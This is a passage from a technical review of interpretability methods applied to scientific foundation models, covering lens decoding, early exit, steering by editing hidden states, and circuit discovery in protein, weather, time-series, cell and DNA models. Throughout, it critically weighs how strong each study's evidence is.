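The first term depends only on the distance between the positions, the second on the content of the position receiving attention, and the third on the content of the position attending. A head that always attends to the previous token is purely positional, while one that attends to every cysteine depends only on content, which Hart and colleagues call semantic. The third term is the same for every *j*, so it cancels out when the head normalises its weights. The ratio of the variance of *a* to the variance of *b*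 therefore shows whether position or content matters more to a head.

Hart and colleagues computed this ratio for 1,000 proteins and 1,000 text excerpts, using four pairs of protein and text models with the same architecture within each pair. They then measured how much the ratio varied across inputs, layers and heads. Each cell contains the text model's variance, followed by the protein model's.

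| Architecture | Across inputs | Across layers | Across heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.49, 1.26 | 2.97, 7.32 | 2.41, 4.62 |
| ALBERT | 0.29, 0.75 | 2.04, 2.99 | 2.06, 3.85 |
| T5 | 0.44, 0.88 | 1.46, 2.57 | 2.66, 3.44 |
| XLNet | 0.83, 0.45 | 3.46, 2.39 | 2.46, 1.73 |

In three of the four pairs, the protein model varied more on every measure. XLNet showed the opposite pattern. Hart and colleagues attribute this to its training, which shuffles the order in which the model predicts tokens and so changes what position means. That explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result. With only four pairs, one exception also weakens the general claim considerably. The three-term formula is only an approximation, and attention scores rebuilt from it correlated with the real ones at 0.60 to 0.90.

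The variation between layers led Hart and colleagues to try *early exit*, which lets a model stop before its last layer. They attached a small network to every layer of ESM-2, ProtBERT and ProtAlBERT and trained it to predict a label such as the type of reaction an enzyme catalyses. For a new protein, the model runs one layer at a time and stops once the attached network's confidence exceeds a threshold. If no layer's prediction reaches the threshold, the method uses the most confident prediction.

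On three tasks that don't involve structure (enzyme type, biological process and location in the cell), early exit scored 0.4 to 7.01 percentage points higher than the last layer while running over 10% fewer layers. For enzyme type, ESM-2 gained 2.85 points, and it could match the last layer's score with about half the computation. In text models, a similar method from 2020 saved computation but usually lost accuracy. On secondary structure, which describes whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither, early exit also saved computation but lowered accuracy.

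Choosing a different layer for each protein probably contributed little to these gains, because early exit didn't consistently beat the best single layer. Hart and colleagues also found no meaningful link between a layer's attention ratio and the decision to stop there, so the attention results don't explain the gains. The highest figures may also be slightly too high, because they come from trying a range of thresholds rather than choosing one on separate data.

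A middle layer can do better than the last one because the last layers prepare the hidden state specifically for predicting amino acids. Information about a protein's location in the cell may help with that prediction early on, but later layers can overwrite it once the model has narrowed down the likely amino acids. Secondary structure directly limits which amino acids fit at a position, so it probably stays useful for longer. This pattern may not be unique to proteins, since Siji and colleagues cite work on language models in which middle layers also outperformed the last one on many tasks that reuse hidden states.

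The networks that Hart and colleagues attached to each layer are task heads, which are trained on outside labels. A task head can show that layer 20 contains information about enzyme type, even though ESM-2 never predicts enzyme types. A lens instead decodes the model's own prediction. When a lens is scored by agreement with the final output, no layer can score higher than the last, which matches that output perfectly. A middle layer can therefore be best for a task head while the amino-acid prediction is still improving, so high early-exit scores are not evidence for or against iterative refinement.

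### Time series and DNA

There is much less direct evidence for the remaining models. Chronos suits the logit lens well because its output layer chooses among bins, much as a language model's chooses among words. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* applied that output layer after each layer of the decoder. The first layers produced several possible continuations, some of which didn't connect to the end of the history. The middle layers changed little and made the predictions less certain on average across 401 forecasts. The last layer narrowed the predictions to one continuation, whose basic shape had been present since the first layer.

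This looks more like choosing among early guesses than gradually improving one. But the study used no translators, so the uncertainty in the middle could come from the same drift that made direct decoding fail in weather models. Removing components gives firmer evidence that the middle layers do little. In TimesFM 2.5, removing 28% of the attention heads and two MLPs from the middle layers raised the forecast error by only about 6%.

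For DNA models, the available work compares hidden states with each other rather than decoding them into nucleotides. In *GDTR*, Cho, Kang and colleagues recorded the first layer at which each nucleotide's hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 stabilized relative to the final one. Splice sites, where cells cut introns out of RNA, stabilized about two layers earlier than other positions. The difference was 0.43 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the sequence around a splice site but kept its central two-letter motif, the motif stabilized 3.18 layers earlier. This suggests that Evo 2 uses extra layers to combine the motif with its surroundings.

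A single layer can also give a misleading picture of where a DNA model holds information. In *Representative vs. Load-bearing Layers*, Cho, Kim and Kim measured how much 8,008 human genetic variants changed the hidden state at each layer of Evo 2 and another DNA model. A classifier using all the layers depended most on a different layer from the one that was most informative by itself.

### How far iterative refinement holds

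GraphCast's nearly straight fall in error is not enough by itself to show refinement, because layers that refine nothing could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of 16 layers added an independent random vector of the same size. The best linear prediction of the final hidden state would leave half its variance unexplained after layer 8 and a quarter after layer 12, so the error would fall in a straight line. Fitting translators to an untrained network would have provided a useful comparison, but Beylich and colleagues do not report one. However, random additions would not produce an early state that already decodes to something close to the final forecast, followed by progressively smaller and more local corrections.

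Iterative refinement therefore carried over to the three weather models and most of the protein families, in the sense that linear maps can decode a usable prediction from early layers and a better one from later layers. It fits ESM-3 less well, and the best available evidence on Chronos goes against it. Whether it holds for DNA models is still unknown. The plain logit lens is not a safe way to test for iterative refinement in a new model, because using it on the weather models would have led to the wrong conclusion that their early layers contained no forecast.

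Decoding can't establish the stronger assumption that later layers use the running prediction. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a prediction decoded from an earlier layer, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise calls the logit lens correlational.

Belrose and colleagues tested the stronger version in language models by finding the directions in the hidden state that most affected the tuned lens's output, then removing them and running the rest of the model. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to have the largest effect on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). Beylich and colleagues did not alter any hidden states, so it remains unknown whether a weather model's later blocks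 use the forecast that a translator can decode or something else in the same hidden state.

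## Steering outputs by editing hidden states

Steering changes a network's output in a chosen way by editing its hidden states while it runs. It directly tests whether the network uses the information in those states to produce its output. But almost any large enough edit changes the output, so a convincing test also has to show that the output changed in the intended way.

### Making and adding a steering vector

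The usual recipe comes from language models. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 method that ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between their hidden states. Later versions average over many examples on each side, so that no single prompt matters much. If m₊(ℓ) and m₋(ℓ) are the average hidden states of the two sets after layer ℓ, the steering vector and the edit are

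v(ℓ) = m₊(ℓ) − m₋(ℓ)

h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + λ v(ℓ)

λ sets the strength of the edit. At λ = 1, a hidden state at the average of the second set moves exactly to the average of the first, and a negative λ steers the opposite way. A λ that is too small barely changes the output, and one that is too large gives the later layers hidden states unlike any that occurred in training.

The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the rising series in one set also have higher values than the flat series in the other, adding the vector may raise a forecast's level as well as its slope.

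### Trends, waves and heartbeats

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, steered MOMENT and Chronos. They generated constant series, rising series and sine waves, and computed a separate vector for every position in every layer. They used medians instead of means, though this choice made no noticeable difference. When they added the vectors to the hidden states of a constant series, MOMENT's reconstruction and Chronos's forecast rose, oscillated or did both, depending on the vectors.

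Steering worked well at a strength of λ = 1 in MOMENT, while Chronos needed about 0.1. These values aren't comparable with strengths for single-layer edits, because edits to successive layers accumulate in the residual stream.

The plots show clear effects, but all the sine waves had the same amplitude, period and starting point. Because the edit has a separate vector for each position, it could store that wave and copy it into the output without using any general concept of periodicity. Editing a single position didn't produce the intended output, which fits both this explanation and a concept that the network spreads over all positions. Wiliński and colleagues report only plots of the steered outputs, though they could have measured the slope and period.

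They also steered real heartbeat recordings from normal towards abnormal. A classifier built on MOMENT had correctly labelled 30 heartbeats as normal, but it labelled all 30 as abnormal after steering. If the classifier reads MOMENT's final hidden states, as is usual, the edit moved its input directly towards the abnormal class, so the labels were very likely to flip. Nobody checked whether a steered heartbeat would look abnormal to a cardiologist or to a separate classifier.

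In the same study, Wiliński and colleagues found that many neighbouring layers are near duplicates. They compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers represent the same inputs. In the large version of MOMENT, layers 1–5, 9–18 and 19–23 formed blocks of similar layers, and the large version of Chronos had four such blocks. They then kept the first and last layer of a block and skipped the rest. Skipping the middle of layers 19–23 left MOMENT's error in filling in missing values unchanged or slightly lower on five of nine datasets. Skipping the middle of layers 9–18 nearly doubled the error on electricity data, from 0.372 to 0.716.

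Layers with similar hidden states can still be necessary, and some similarity is unavoidable in a residual stream. But after fine-tuning, a version of MOMENT with all three blocks pruned forecast about as well as the original.

### Transplanting a market crash

Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, replaced statistics of the hidden states instead of adding a vector. They ran Toto and Chronos on stretches of the NASDAQ-100 share index from calm periods and from the crashes of 2000, 2008 and 2020. For each entry of the hidden state, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all positions in a stretch, then imposed the crash's values on the calm period:

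h′ = σ(crash) × (h − μ(calm)) / σ(calm) + μ(crash)

Both models then forecast a fall. Transplanting statistics from a calm period into a crash made the forecasts more stable. Statistics from 2000 produced steeper falls than those from 2008, and those from 2020 produced milder ones. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a concept of a market crash, including its severity.

The Toto result is much weaker than it looks. Each stretch covered 128 days, and Toto reads 64 days per patch, so each entry had only two values. Suppose an entry is 3 and then 5 in the calm period, and 10 and then 2 in the crash. The calm values standardise to −1 and 1. The crash values have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, so the edited values are 2 and 10. With two positions, the formula always returns the crash's own two values, sometimes in swapped order. Toto's later layers therefore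 received something close to the crash's own hidden states, so their prediction of a fall is unsurprising.

Chronos has one position per day, so this problem doesn't arise. But the transplanted statistics may reflect only that prices were falling and volatile. Statistics from a falling temperature record might have had the same effect, and Sanyal and colleagues don't report such a control.

In Toto, Sanyal and colleagues also transplanted statistics from simulated crashes of known severity into a calm series. More severe crashes produced steeper forecast falls and wider uncertainty. The simulation settings imply average falls of about 0.02%, 0.18% and 0.57% per step at severities of 0.2, 1 and 2, so a forecast that took on the crash's dynamics should fall about three times as fast at 2 as at 1. The published plots show the right order, but the researchers don't compare the size of the forecast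 falls with these values.

### Carrying a rule from one series to another

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested steering on artificial series for which the correct answer is known. The series follow rules that each have a positive and a negative version. In the simplest rule, the next value is the current one multiplied by *a* or −*a*, plus noise. If *a* is 0.3 and the current value is 2, the best forecast is 0.6 under the positive version and −0.6 under the negative one. The last 96 values of each test series were the same under both versions, so only earlier values could show which version applied.

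To make a steering vector, Dai and colleagues used four other series (*donors*) that followed the same rule. They ran TimesFM 2.5 on 512 values of each donor and again on only the last 96, then averaged the differences between the two runs' hidden states after the sixth layer. The vector should therefore represent the information that the longer history adds.

The researchers tested the vector in two ways. In the *transfer* test, they gave TimesFM only 96 values of a new series and added the vector to its hidden states. In the *recovery* test, they gave TimesFM all 512 values but replaced the hidden states at the last three positions with those from the 96-value run. They then added the vector to measure how much accuracy it restored.

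The table compares matched donors with three controls: donors that followed the opposite rule, random vectors of the same size, and donors whose earlier values were shuffled. The numbers are forecast errors relative to those from repeating the last value, so lower is better.

| Test | No vector | Matched | Opposite | Random | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5, transfer | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.268 |
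| TimesFM 2.5, recovery | 0.258 | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.251 |
| Chronos 2, transfer | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.287 | 0.291 |
| Chronos 2, recovery | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.210 | 0.205 |

In TimesFM, matched vectors reduced the error and opposite ones increased it, as expected if the vector encodes the rule. Vectors from matched donors gave lower error than those from opposite donors in all 324 comparisons, across three layers and three strengths. This is stronger evidence than Yang and colleagues' edits provide, because they computed their edits from the correct forecast. The TimesFM vectors came from other series, and the rule affected only which series were chosen as donors.

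However, the transfer closed only about 30% of the gap to the average error of 0.208 that TimesFM has with its full history intact. Shuffled donors also produced about half of the transfer gain, although shuffling destroys most of the evidence for the rule. Part of the vector therefore probably reflects having a longer input of any kind.

The results for Chronos 2 are weaker. Transfer didn't reduce the overall error, and in the recovery test opposite donors produced about half the improvement of matched ones. Matched donors still did better than opposite ones in every condition, so the vector seems to carry some information about the rule.

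### Vortices in simulated fluids

Walrus is a transformer trained on a wide range of physical simulations. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) took its average hidden state for flows with vortices and subtracted its average for smooth flows. Adding the resulting vector made vortices appear in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed existing ones. Similar vectors made a fluid mix faster or sped up the whole simulation. The vortex vector even turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction.

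As with the sine waves, a vector with separate values for each location can store a particular vortex. When Fear and colleagues averaged the vector over locations, it produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex, even at a higher strength. The averaged vector is better evidence of a general concept, and it produced more natural-looking pressure and velocity fields. Steering away from vortices with the full vector inverted the pressure pattern when it should have flattened it.

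Fear and colleagues leave open whether the steered flows are physically realistic. They could have checked the mixing edit by running an ordinary simulator with a higher diffusion rate and comparing its flow with the steered one.

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tested whether the choice of representation matters. Their network predicts the flow past a cylinder, where vortices form at regular intervals. It was trained only on such flows, so it isn't a foundation model. They tried to shift the vortices by eight frames, about a third of a cycle.

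The procedure looks for two features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Rotating such a pair (*a*, *b*) by an angle φ shifts its timing without changing its strength:

a′ = a cos φ − b sin φ

b′ = a sin φ + b cos φ

Hu and colleagues applied this procedure to SAE features, principal components and raw entries of the hidden state, and optimised the angles to match the target. They also tried three simpler edits on SAE features.

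| Edit | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating SAE features | 26.1% |
| Rotating principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating raw entries | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to SAE features | 0.0% |
| Multiplying SAE features by a constant | −118.6% |
| Fixing SAE features at a constant | −494.1% |

This is a fairer test of an SAE than most, because it applies the same rotation procedure to each representation. The SAE did have the advantage of more features to choose from, with 1,024 compared with 128 principal components or raw entries. Hu and colleagues also chose the settings and reported the results on the same single test flow.

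The practical value is less clear. The target was the network's own forecast shifted by eight frames, so applying that shift directly to the output would have removed all the error. SAE steering left an error 99% as large as the target velocities, while forecasting zero everywhere would have left an error of 100%.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the simpler edits used in language models don't transfer to oscillating flows. This makes sense for adding a constant, which can't change when an oscillation peaks. The result for multiplication is doubtful. Multiplying by 1 would have left the forecast unchanged and scored 0%, so a score of −118.6% suggests that the optimisation failed.

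### Judging a steered output

Steered text has no single correct version, so a judge has to rate it. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o rates each text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: fluency, following the instruction and including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, found that SAE steering did worse than simple baselines.

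Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results by using tagged forum posts to help label features and tuning the steering strength for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but it still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. They also found that GPT-4o gave some texts a zero for the concept when they clearly contained it. Error bars are sometimes missing too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) couldn't add any to a published comparison of one sentiment edit under four prompts, because the original study gave only averages of three runs.

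Protein designers have a better test, since they can make a steered protein in the laboratory, but they often rely on another model's prediction instead. *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) applied the steering method used on language models to ESM-2 and ESM-3. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how such a prediction can mislead. As ESM-2 was steered more strongly towards soluble proteins, the average predicted solubility rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but the confidence of a separate structure predictor fell from 0.66 to 0.32, and ESM-2's hidden states grew more like those for random amino acids. In one case, ESM-2 produced a chain made only of glycine, which the solubility predictor scored at 0.99.

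Zhang and colleagues proposed discarding sequences whose hidden states look unnatural. At one strength, this kept only 16% of the sequences but raised average structural confidence from 0.40 to 0.65 and also raised predicted solubility. Both scores are predictions, and nobody made the proteins to test them.

Researchers can check whether a change in a forecast has the right size and shape, and whether the forecast obeys physical laws. The expected size and shape can come from a known rule, as with artificial series, or from experiments on real equipment. Bai randomly varied the controls of two physical systems and found that forecasting models responded two to five times too weakly to those changes. That test changed the inputs, but the same measurements could show whether a hidden-state edit has an effect of the right size. Physical laws are a separate check, because a forecast can obey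 them and still change by the wrong amount.

The table also includes three experiments from earlier sections.

| Study | What the edit changed | Evidence that the change was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wiliński and colleagues | trends, waves and heartbeat labels | none beyond plots and the classifier |
| Sanyal and colleagues | forecast market falls | order of severity, but not size |
| Fear and colleagues | vortices, mixing and speed | appearance only |
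| Zhang and colleagues | predicted solubility | evidence against, from structural confidence |
| Hu and colleagues | timing of vortices | partial match to a shifted forecast |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | strength of a hurricane | wind and pressure stayed in balance, but no reference for size |
| Simon and Zou | probability of glycine | the change appeared at the expected position |
| Yang and colleagues | forecasts of artificial series | close match, but computed from the answer |
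| Dai and colleagues | forecasts of artificial series | smaller error against a known rule, with controls |

The edits to TimesFM by Dai and colleagues are the best evidence that steering can change a forecast correctly, but they cover only one-step forecasts of simple artificial series. Wiliński, Fear, Sanyal and their colleagues show that steering can produce large, recognisable changes in realistic models, but none of these studies reports the effect of a random edit of the same size.

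## Tracing circuits in protein, cell and DNA models

A steering experiment shows that editing a hidden state changes the output, but it doesn't show which parts of the network normally produce that output. Circuit discovery looks for those parts. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's attention heads, MLPs, neurons or features that reproduces most of its behaviour on one task. If circuits in scientific models contain the same kinds of parts as circuits in language models, researchers can apply what they learned from language models to each new network.

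### How researchers find a circuit

The method needs pairs of inputs that differ only in what matters to the task. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how ESM-3 and ESM-C fill in a hidden amino acid when the protein contains a second copy of the surrounding segment. In one example, the segment with the gap is RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG and the other copy is KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, so the answer is V. The *counterfactual* input keeps the segment with the gap and replaces every amino acid in the other copy with the one that evolution most readily substitutes for it. The other copy becomes RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA, which no longer indicates the answer.

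To test one attention head by *patching*, a researcher runs the model on the original protein but replaces that head's output with its output on the counterfactual. If the log probability of V falls sharply, the head carries information about the second copy. ESM-3 has 1,152 heads, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Pomerants and colleagues therefore used an approximation:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

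Here *a* is the component's output on the original input, *a′* is its output on the counterfactual, and *g* is the gradient of the log probability with respect to that output, averaged over five steps between the two inputs. One set of gradients gives an estimate for every component. Averaging helps because a gradient taken only at the original input can be close to zero when the model already assigns its answer a probability near 1.

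They ranked the components by this estimate and added them to the circuit from the top down. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its counterfactual values and calculated *faithfulness*:

F = (L(circuit) − L(counterfactual)) / (L(full model) − L(counterfactual))

L is the average log probability of the correct amino acid. Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is −0.1 for the full model, −2.1 on the counterfactual and −0.4 for the circuit. Then F is 1.7/2.0 = 0.85, which is the threshold Pomerants and colleagues used. These values of L mean that the full model typically gives the correct amino acid a probability of 90%, and the circuit gives it 67%. A circuit can therefore pass the test and still give the correct answer a noticeably lower probability than the full model does.

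### The repeat circuit in ESM-3 and ESM-C

Pomerants and colleagues used three kinds of repeats. The first were identical segments of 10 to 30 amino acids placed in random sequences, so an amino acid in one copy could be predicted only from the other copy. The second were identical repeats in natural proteins, and the third were natural repeats in which up to half of the amino acids had changed.

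| Repeats | ESM-3 accuracy | ESM-C accuracy | Components needed, ESM-3 | Components needed, ESM-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, random sequences | 99.8% | 99.9% | about 14% | about 25% |
| Identical, natural proteins | 99.0% | 99.4% | about 14% | about 25% |
| Approximate, natural proteins | 79.0% | 79.7% | about 17% | about 25% |

The percentages understate the circuits' size because a whole MLP counts as one component. ESM-3's circuit for approximate repeats contains about 158 of the 1,152 heads but 46 MLPs, nearly all of them, and MLPs usually hold most of a transformer's weights. Pomerants and colleagues then removed neurons from the circuits' MLPs. Keeping about 3% of the neurons per layer in ESM-3 and 7% in ESM-C was enough for roughly 80% faithfulness, so the circuits are sparse at the level of neurons.

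The neurons selected for ESM-3's circuits varied more between runs than the heads did. Across five runs on different proteins, 180 heads appeared in at least one circuit, and 149 of them appeared in four or more. Of the 9,461 neurons that appeared in at least one circuit, 3,394 appeared in four or more. Some neurons may matter only for particular proteins, which would make it hard to list all of the circuit's neurons.

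The circuit for approximate repeats also works on identical ones, but the circuits for identical repeats don't fully recover performance on approximate ones. This suggests that the circuits share a core, and that the one for approximate repeats has extra parts that handle mutations. The core also doesn't depend much on how the researchers corrupted the second copy. When they shuffled its amino acids instead of substituting them, they found a larger circuit that contained most of the same components and 83% of the same neurons.

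All these circuits describe successful predictions, because Pomerants and colleagues excluded proteins on which the models did poorly.

### From neighbours to a copied amino acid

Pomerants and colleagues divide the computation into three phases. In the early layers, *relative-position heads* attend to positions a fixed distance to the left or right, which adds information about the neighbours to each hidden state. Neurons in the same layers respond to groups of amino acids that are chemically similar or often replace each other.

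In the middle layers, a few induction heads attend from the hidden position to the matching position in the other copy and raise the probability of the amino acid found there. Neurons in these layers that are active inside repeats mostly lower the probability of the correct amino acid.

In the last layers, the MLPs adjust the final probabilities. Heads that favour particular amino acids make a smaller contribution.

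These induction heads can't find their target by matching the current token, as induction heads in a chatbot's network do, because in ESM-3 the position that needs a prediction has no amino acid to match. The other copy can also be on either side. The head has to find the matching position from the surrounding amino acids, probably using information the relative-position heads have gathered. Language models have a similar division of labour, in which a *previous-token head* first records the preceding word at each position.

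The evidence for this order comes partly from applying the logit lens to the outputs of heads and MLPs. The plain lens can miss information in early layers, so it is weak evidence that the early parts contribute only indirectly. However, the attribution scores also support this conclusion. In ESM-3, the average direct effect of induction heads on the output was about 16 times that of relative-position heads.

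The models' failures also fit this account. ESM-3's accuracy was 45% on repeats of at most ten amino acids with 25–50% substitutions, and 96% on equally divergent repeats longer than 25. When Pomerants and colleagues gradually mutated one copy, the importance of the induction heads dropped sharply at 30–40% substitutions for repeats of length 10, but not until 75–80% for length 30. The importance of any part that uses the second copy should fall once that copy stops being useful, so this result isn't an independent test of the heads.

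Accuracy was low when the copies differed by insertions or deletions, at 42.9% for ESM-3 and 48.1% for ESM-C. Heads that attend a fixed distance away might well work poorly here, since an insertion shifts all the neighbours on one side. Nobody has traced a circuit for these cases.

| Part of the circuit | Number in ESM-3 | Number in ESM-C | Known from language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-position heads | 99 | 62 | yes |
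| Induction heads | 7 | 12 | yes, in left-to-right form |
| Neurons active inside repeats | many | many | yes |
| Heads favouring certain amino acids | 43 | 28 | no |
| Neurons for interchangeable amino acids | many | many | no |
| Neurons for amino acids that break helices | several | none | no |

The components in the last three rows respond to protein-specific features, but the way they work may not be specific to proteins. Language models also have neurons that respond to groups of related words. A neuron that responds to both isoleucine and valine, which often replace each other, may be the same kind of component trained on different data.

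Pomerants and colleagues suggest that ESM-3 has the helix-related neurons because its training data included protein structures, while ESM-C's included only sequences. That is plausible, but ESM-3 is also more than twice as large, which could also explain the difference. The neurons respond to glycine and proline, which tend to break up helices, but this doesn't show that they track where helices are in a protein.

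### A circuit that retrieves a default

Cells begin almost every protein with methionine. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, traced how the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 predicts it. They hid the first amino acid of 500 proteins that start with a different one, and the model still predicted methionine for most of them. It did the same for random strings. Some of the 500 may have lost their original methionine after the cell made them, so the prediction is partly reasonable, but it clearly depends little on the rest of the sequence.

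The prediction depends mostly on one head in the final layer, which attends to the marker that ESM-2 places before every sequence and writes a signal for methionine at the hidden position. Removing this head broke the prediction in about 65% of sequences. But it relies on an earlier head, which helps it detect that the hidden position comes first. On its own, the final-layer head restored the prediction in 5% of cases and the earlier head in 50%, while the two together restored it in all of them. Testing only what each head restores on its own would therefore greatly understate the final-layer head's importance. Induction in language models similarly uses an early head to prepare information for a later head's lookup, although the lookup here retrieves a stored default instead of something from the sequence.

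Jedryszek and Crook also found that the methionine circuit competes with other circuits. When they put a chain of alanines after the hidden position, the signal for methionine stayed about constant, while the signal for alanine grew with the length of the chain and became the stronger of the two at nine or ten alanines. When they isolated the methionine circuit from the rest of the network, it predicted methionine at the first position even more strongly than the full model did. But it also predicted methionine at 41% of positions inside proteins, where the full model never did. Faithfulness on the original task would not reveal this, because it measures only how well a circuit does the task researchers selected it for.

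### Circuits of features in Geneformer

A circuit can also consist of SAE features. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) used the dictionaries from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* to connect features across layers. The method sets one feature to zero and records which features in later layers change. If a feature's change is consistent across cells and large relative to its spread, the method draws an *edge* between the two features. Even a small change can qualify if its spread is small enough.

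Kendiukhov started from 120 features with clear biological labels and found 52,116 edges in Geneformer. In 80% of them, removing the earlier feature weakened the later one. Kendiukhov calls these edges "inhibitory", which is confusing because a feature whose removal weakens another normally supports it.

Many edges make biological sense, such as one from DNA repair to the machinery of cell division. When both features had labels, 52.9% of edges joined features that shared at least one. However, a single pair can share more than a hundred labels, so randomly paired features might often share one too, and the 52.9% should be compared with the rate for random pairs. When tested against CRISPR experiments, the circuits correctly predicted the direction of a gene's change 56.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the circuits reflect co-expression more than regulation,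 as the attention maps and the feature atlas had already suggested.

The same study comes closest to testing for reusable components in cell models. Kendiukhov sorted features into biological topics and found 1,142 pairs of topics that both Geneformer and scGPT connect, 10.6 times as many as expected by chance. But two networks that learned the same co-expression patterns would connect the same topics even if their mechanisms were quite different.

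Choosing well-labelled features could bias such a map. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in Geneformer's layer 5 and measured their effects on three later layers. This produced 1,393,850 edges, about 2.5% of the possible connections. The 27-fold expansion that Kendiukhov reports over the earlier map mostly reflects the number of features traced, since the earlier map started from 120 features spread over four layers. The new map also used only 20 cells from one leukaemia line, compared with 200 before.

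The edges are unevenly spread, with an average of 343 per feature but more than 1,000 each for 72 features. The largest of these hubs has 2,138 edges, so all 72 together account for at most 11% of the total, although Kendiukhov describes them as bottlenecks. Eight of the top 20 hubs have no biological label, compared with 46% of all the traced features. Hubs are therefore no less likely to have a label than other features, although Kendiukhov considers the number of unlabelled hubs strikingly high. Studying only labelled features would still miss many hubs.

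To measure redundancy, Kendiukhov removed three features separately and then together, and compared the effects on later features:

R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

If the features acted independently, R would be about 1. R averaged 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway, and the corresponding ratio for pairs was 0.74. Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy, in which each feature carries a copy of the same information.

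Spare copies should instead push R well above 1, because if any one of three features were enough, removing one would change almost nothing and removing all three would change a lot. A ratio below 1 means that single removals already do much of the damage. This could happen if the features lie along one path, which is likely here because each triple took features from layers 0, 5 and 11. It could also happen if a later feature needs all three, in which case R would be about 0.33. The absence of ratios above 1 therefore doesn't rule out such a combined requirement, as Kendiukhov argues it does. The results show that the features' effects overlap, but they don't establish the cause.

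The last experiment concerned differentiation, in which an immature cell becomes specialised. Kendiukhov took 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells and amplified them in immature ones. All three features from the last layer moved the output towards that of mature cells, in every cell tested. Most features from earlier layers moved it the other way.

Kendiukhov concludes that a feature's layer controls the direction of the change. However, the feature with the largest shift towards maturity came from layer 5, and three features are too few to characterise a layer. A last-layer feature also feeds almost directly into the output, so amplifying one chosen for being active in mature cells could be expected to make the output look more mature. The shifts were also tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity. Amplifying random features from each layer would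 have shown whether the 14 were special.

### Transcoders on a cell model

SAEs describe the hidden states between layers but not the computation inside an MLP. A *transcoder* is a wide, sparse network that learns to imitate the MLP itself. It receives the MLP's input *x*, and its training loss compares its output ŷ with the MLP's:

‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

As in an SAE, *z* contains the feature activations, and the second term keeps most of them at zero. The direct contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* in a later layer is then

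zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the direction that feature *i* writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature *j* reads. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can calculate it once for all inputs. Only zᵢ changes from one input to the next. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a limit of using the fixed part alone, which is that parts of the network that depend on context interfere with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, raises a more basic problem. A transcoder can match an MLP's output by a different route, in which case the circuit belongs to the transcoder and not to the original model.

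In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a 410-million-parameter version of Cell2Sentence that names a cell's type from a ranked list of its genes. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 when they removed the MLPs. The transcoders therefore capture a good deal of what the MLPs do. But a rise of 2.15 means the model assigns the correct token about a ninth of its former probability, on a geometric average, so any circuit found this way describes a much worse model than the original.

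Hosokawa and colleagues judged that seven of 20 random features from one layer corresponded to particular genes or gene families. The others mostly responded to fragments of spelling, such as a "2" at the end of a gene's name. Cell2Sentence uses the Pythia language models' tokenizer, which splits gene names into pieces. SAEs also find single-token features in untrained networks.

Their one case study traced a feature that was active when the model correctly identified a cell from the lining of an artery. The circuit included strong contributions from VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, three genes typical of such cells. It also contained many features for ordinary words in the prompt and many that nobody could interpret. The study did not include the simple test of deleting VWF from the list and checking whether the prediction changed. Even success here would be weak evidence about networks that have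 never seen text, because Cell2Sentence also trained on abstracts from the biological literature.

### Learning from examples in DNA and other data

The evidence for DNA models concerns their behaviour. Language models can infer a rule from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called *in-context learning*. Researchers have linked it to induction heads and sometimes to special properties of human language.

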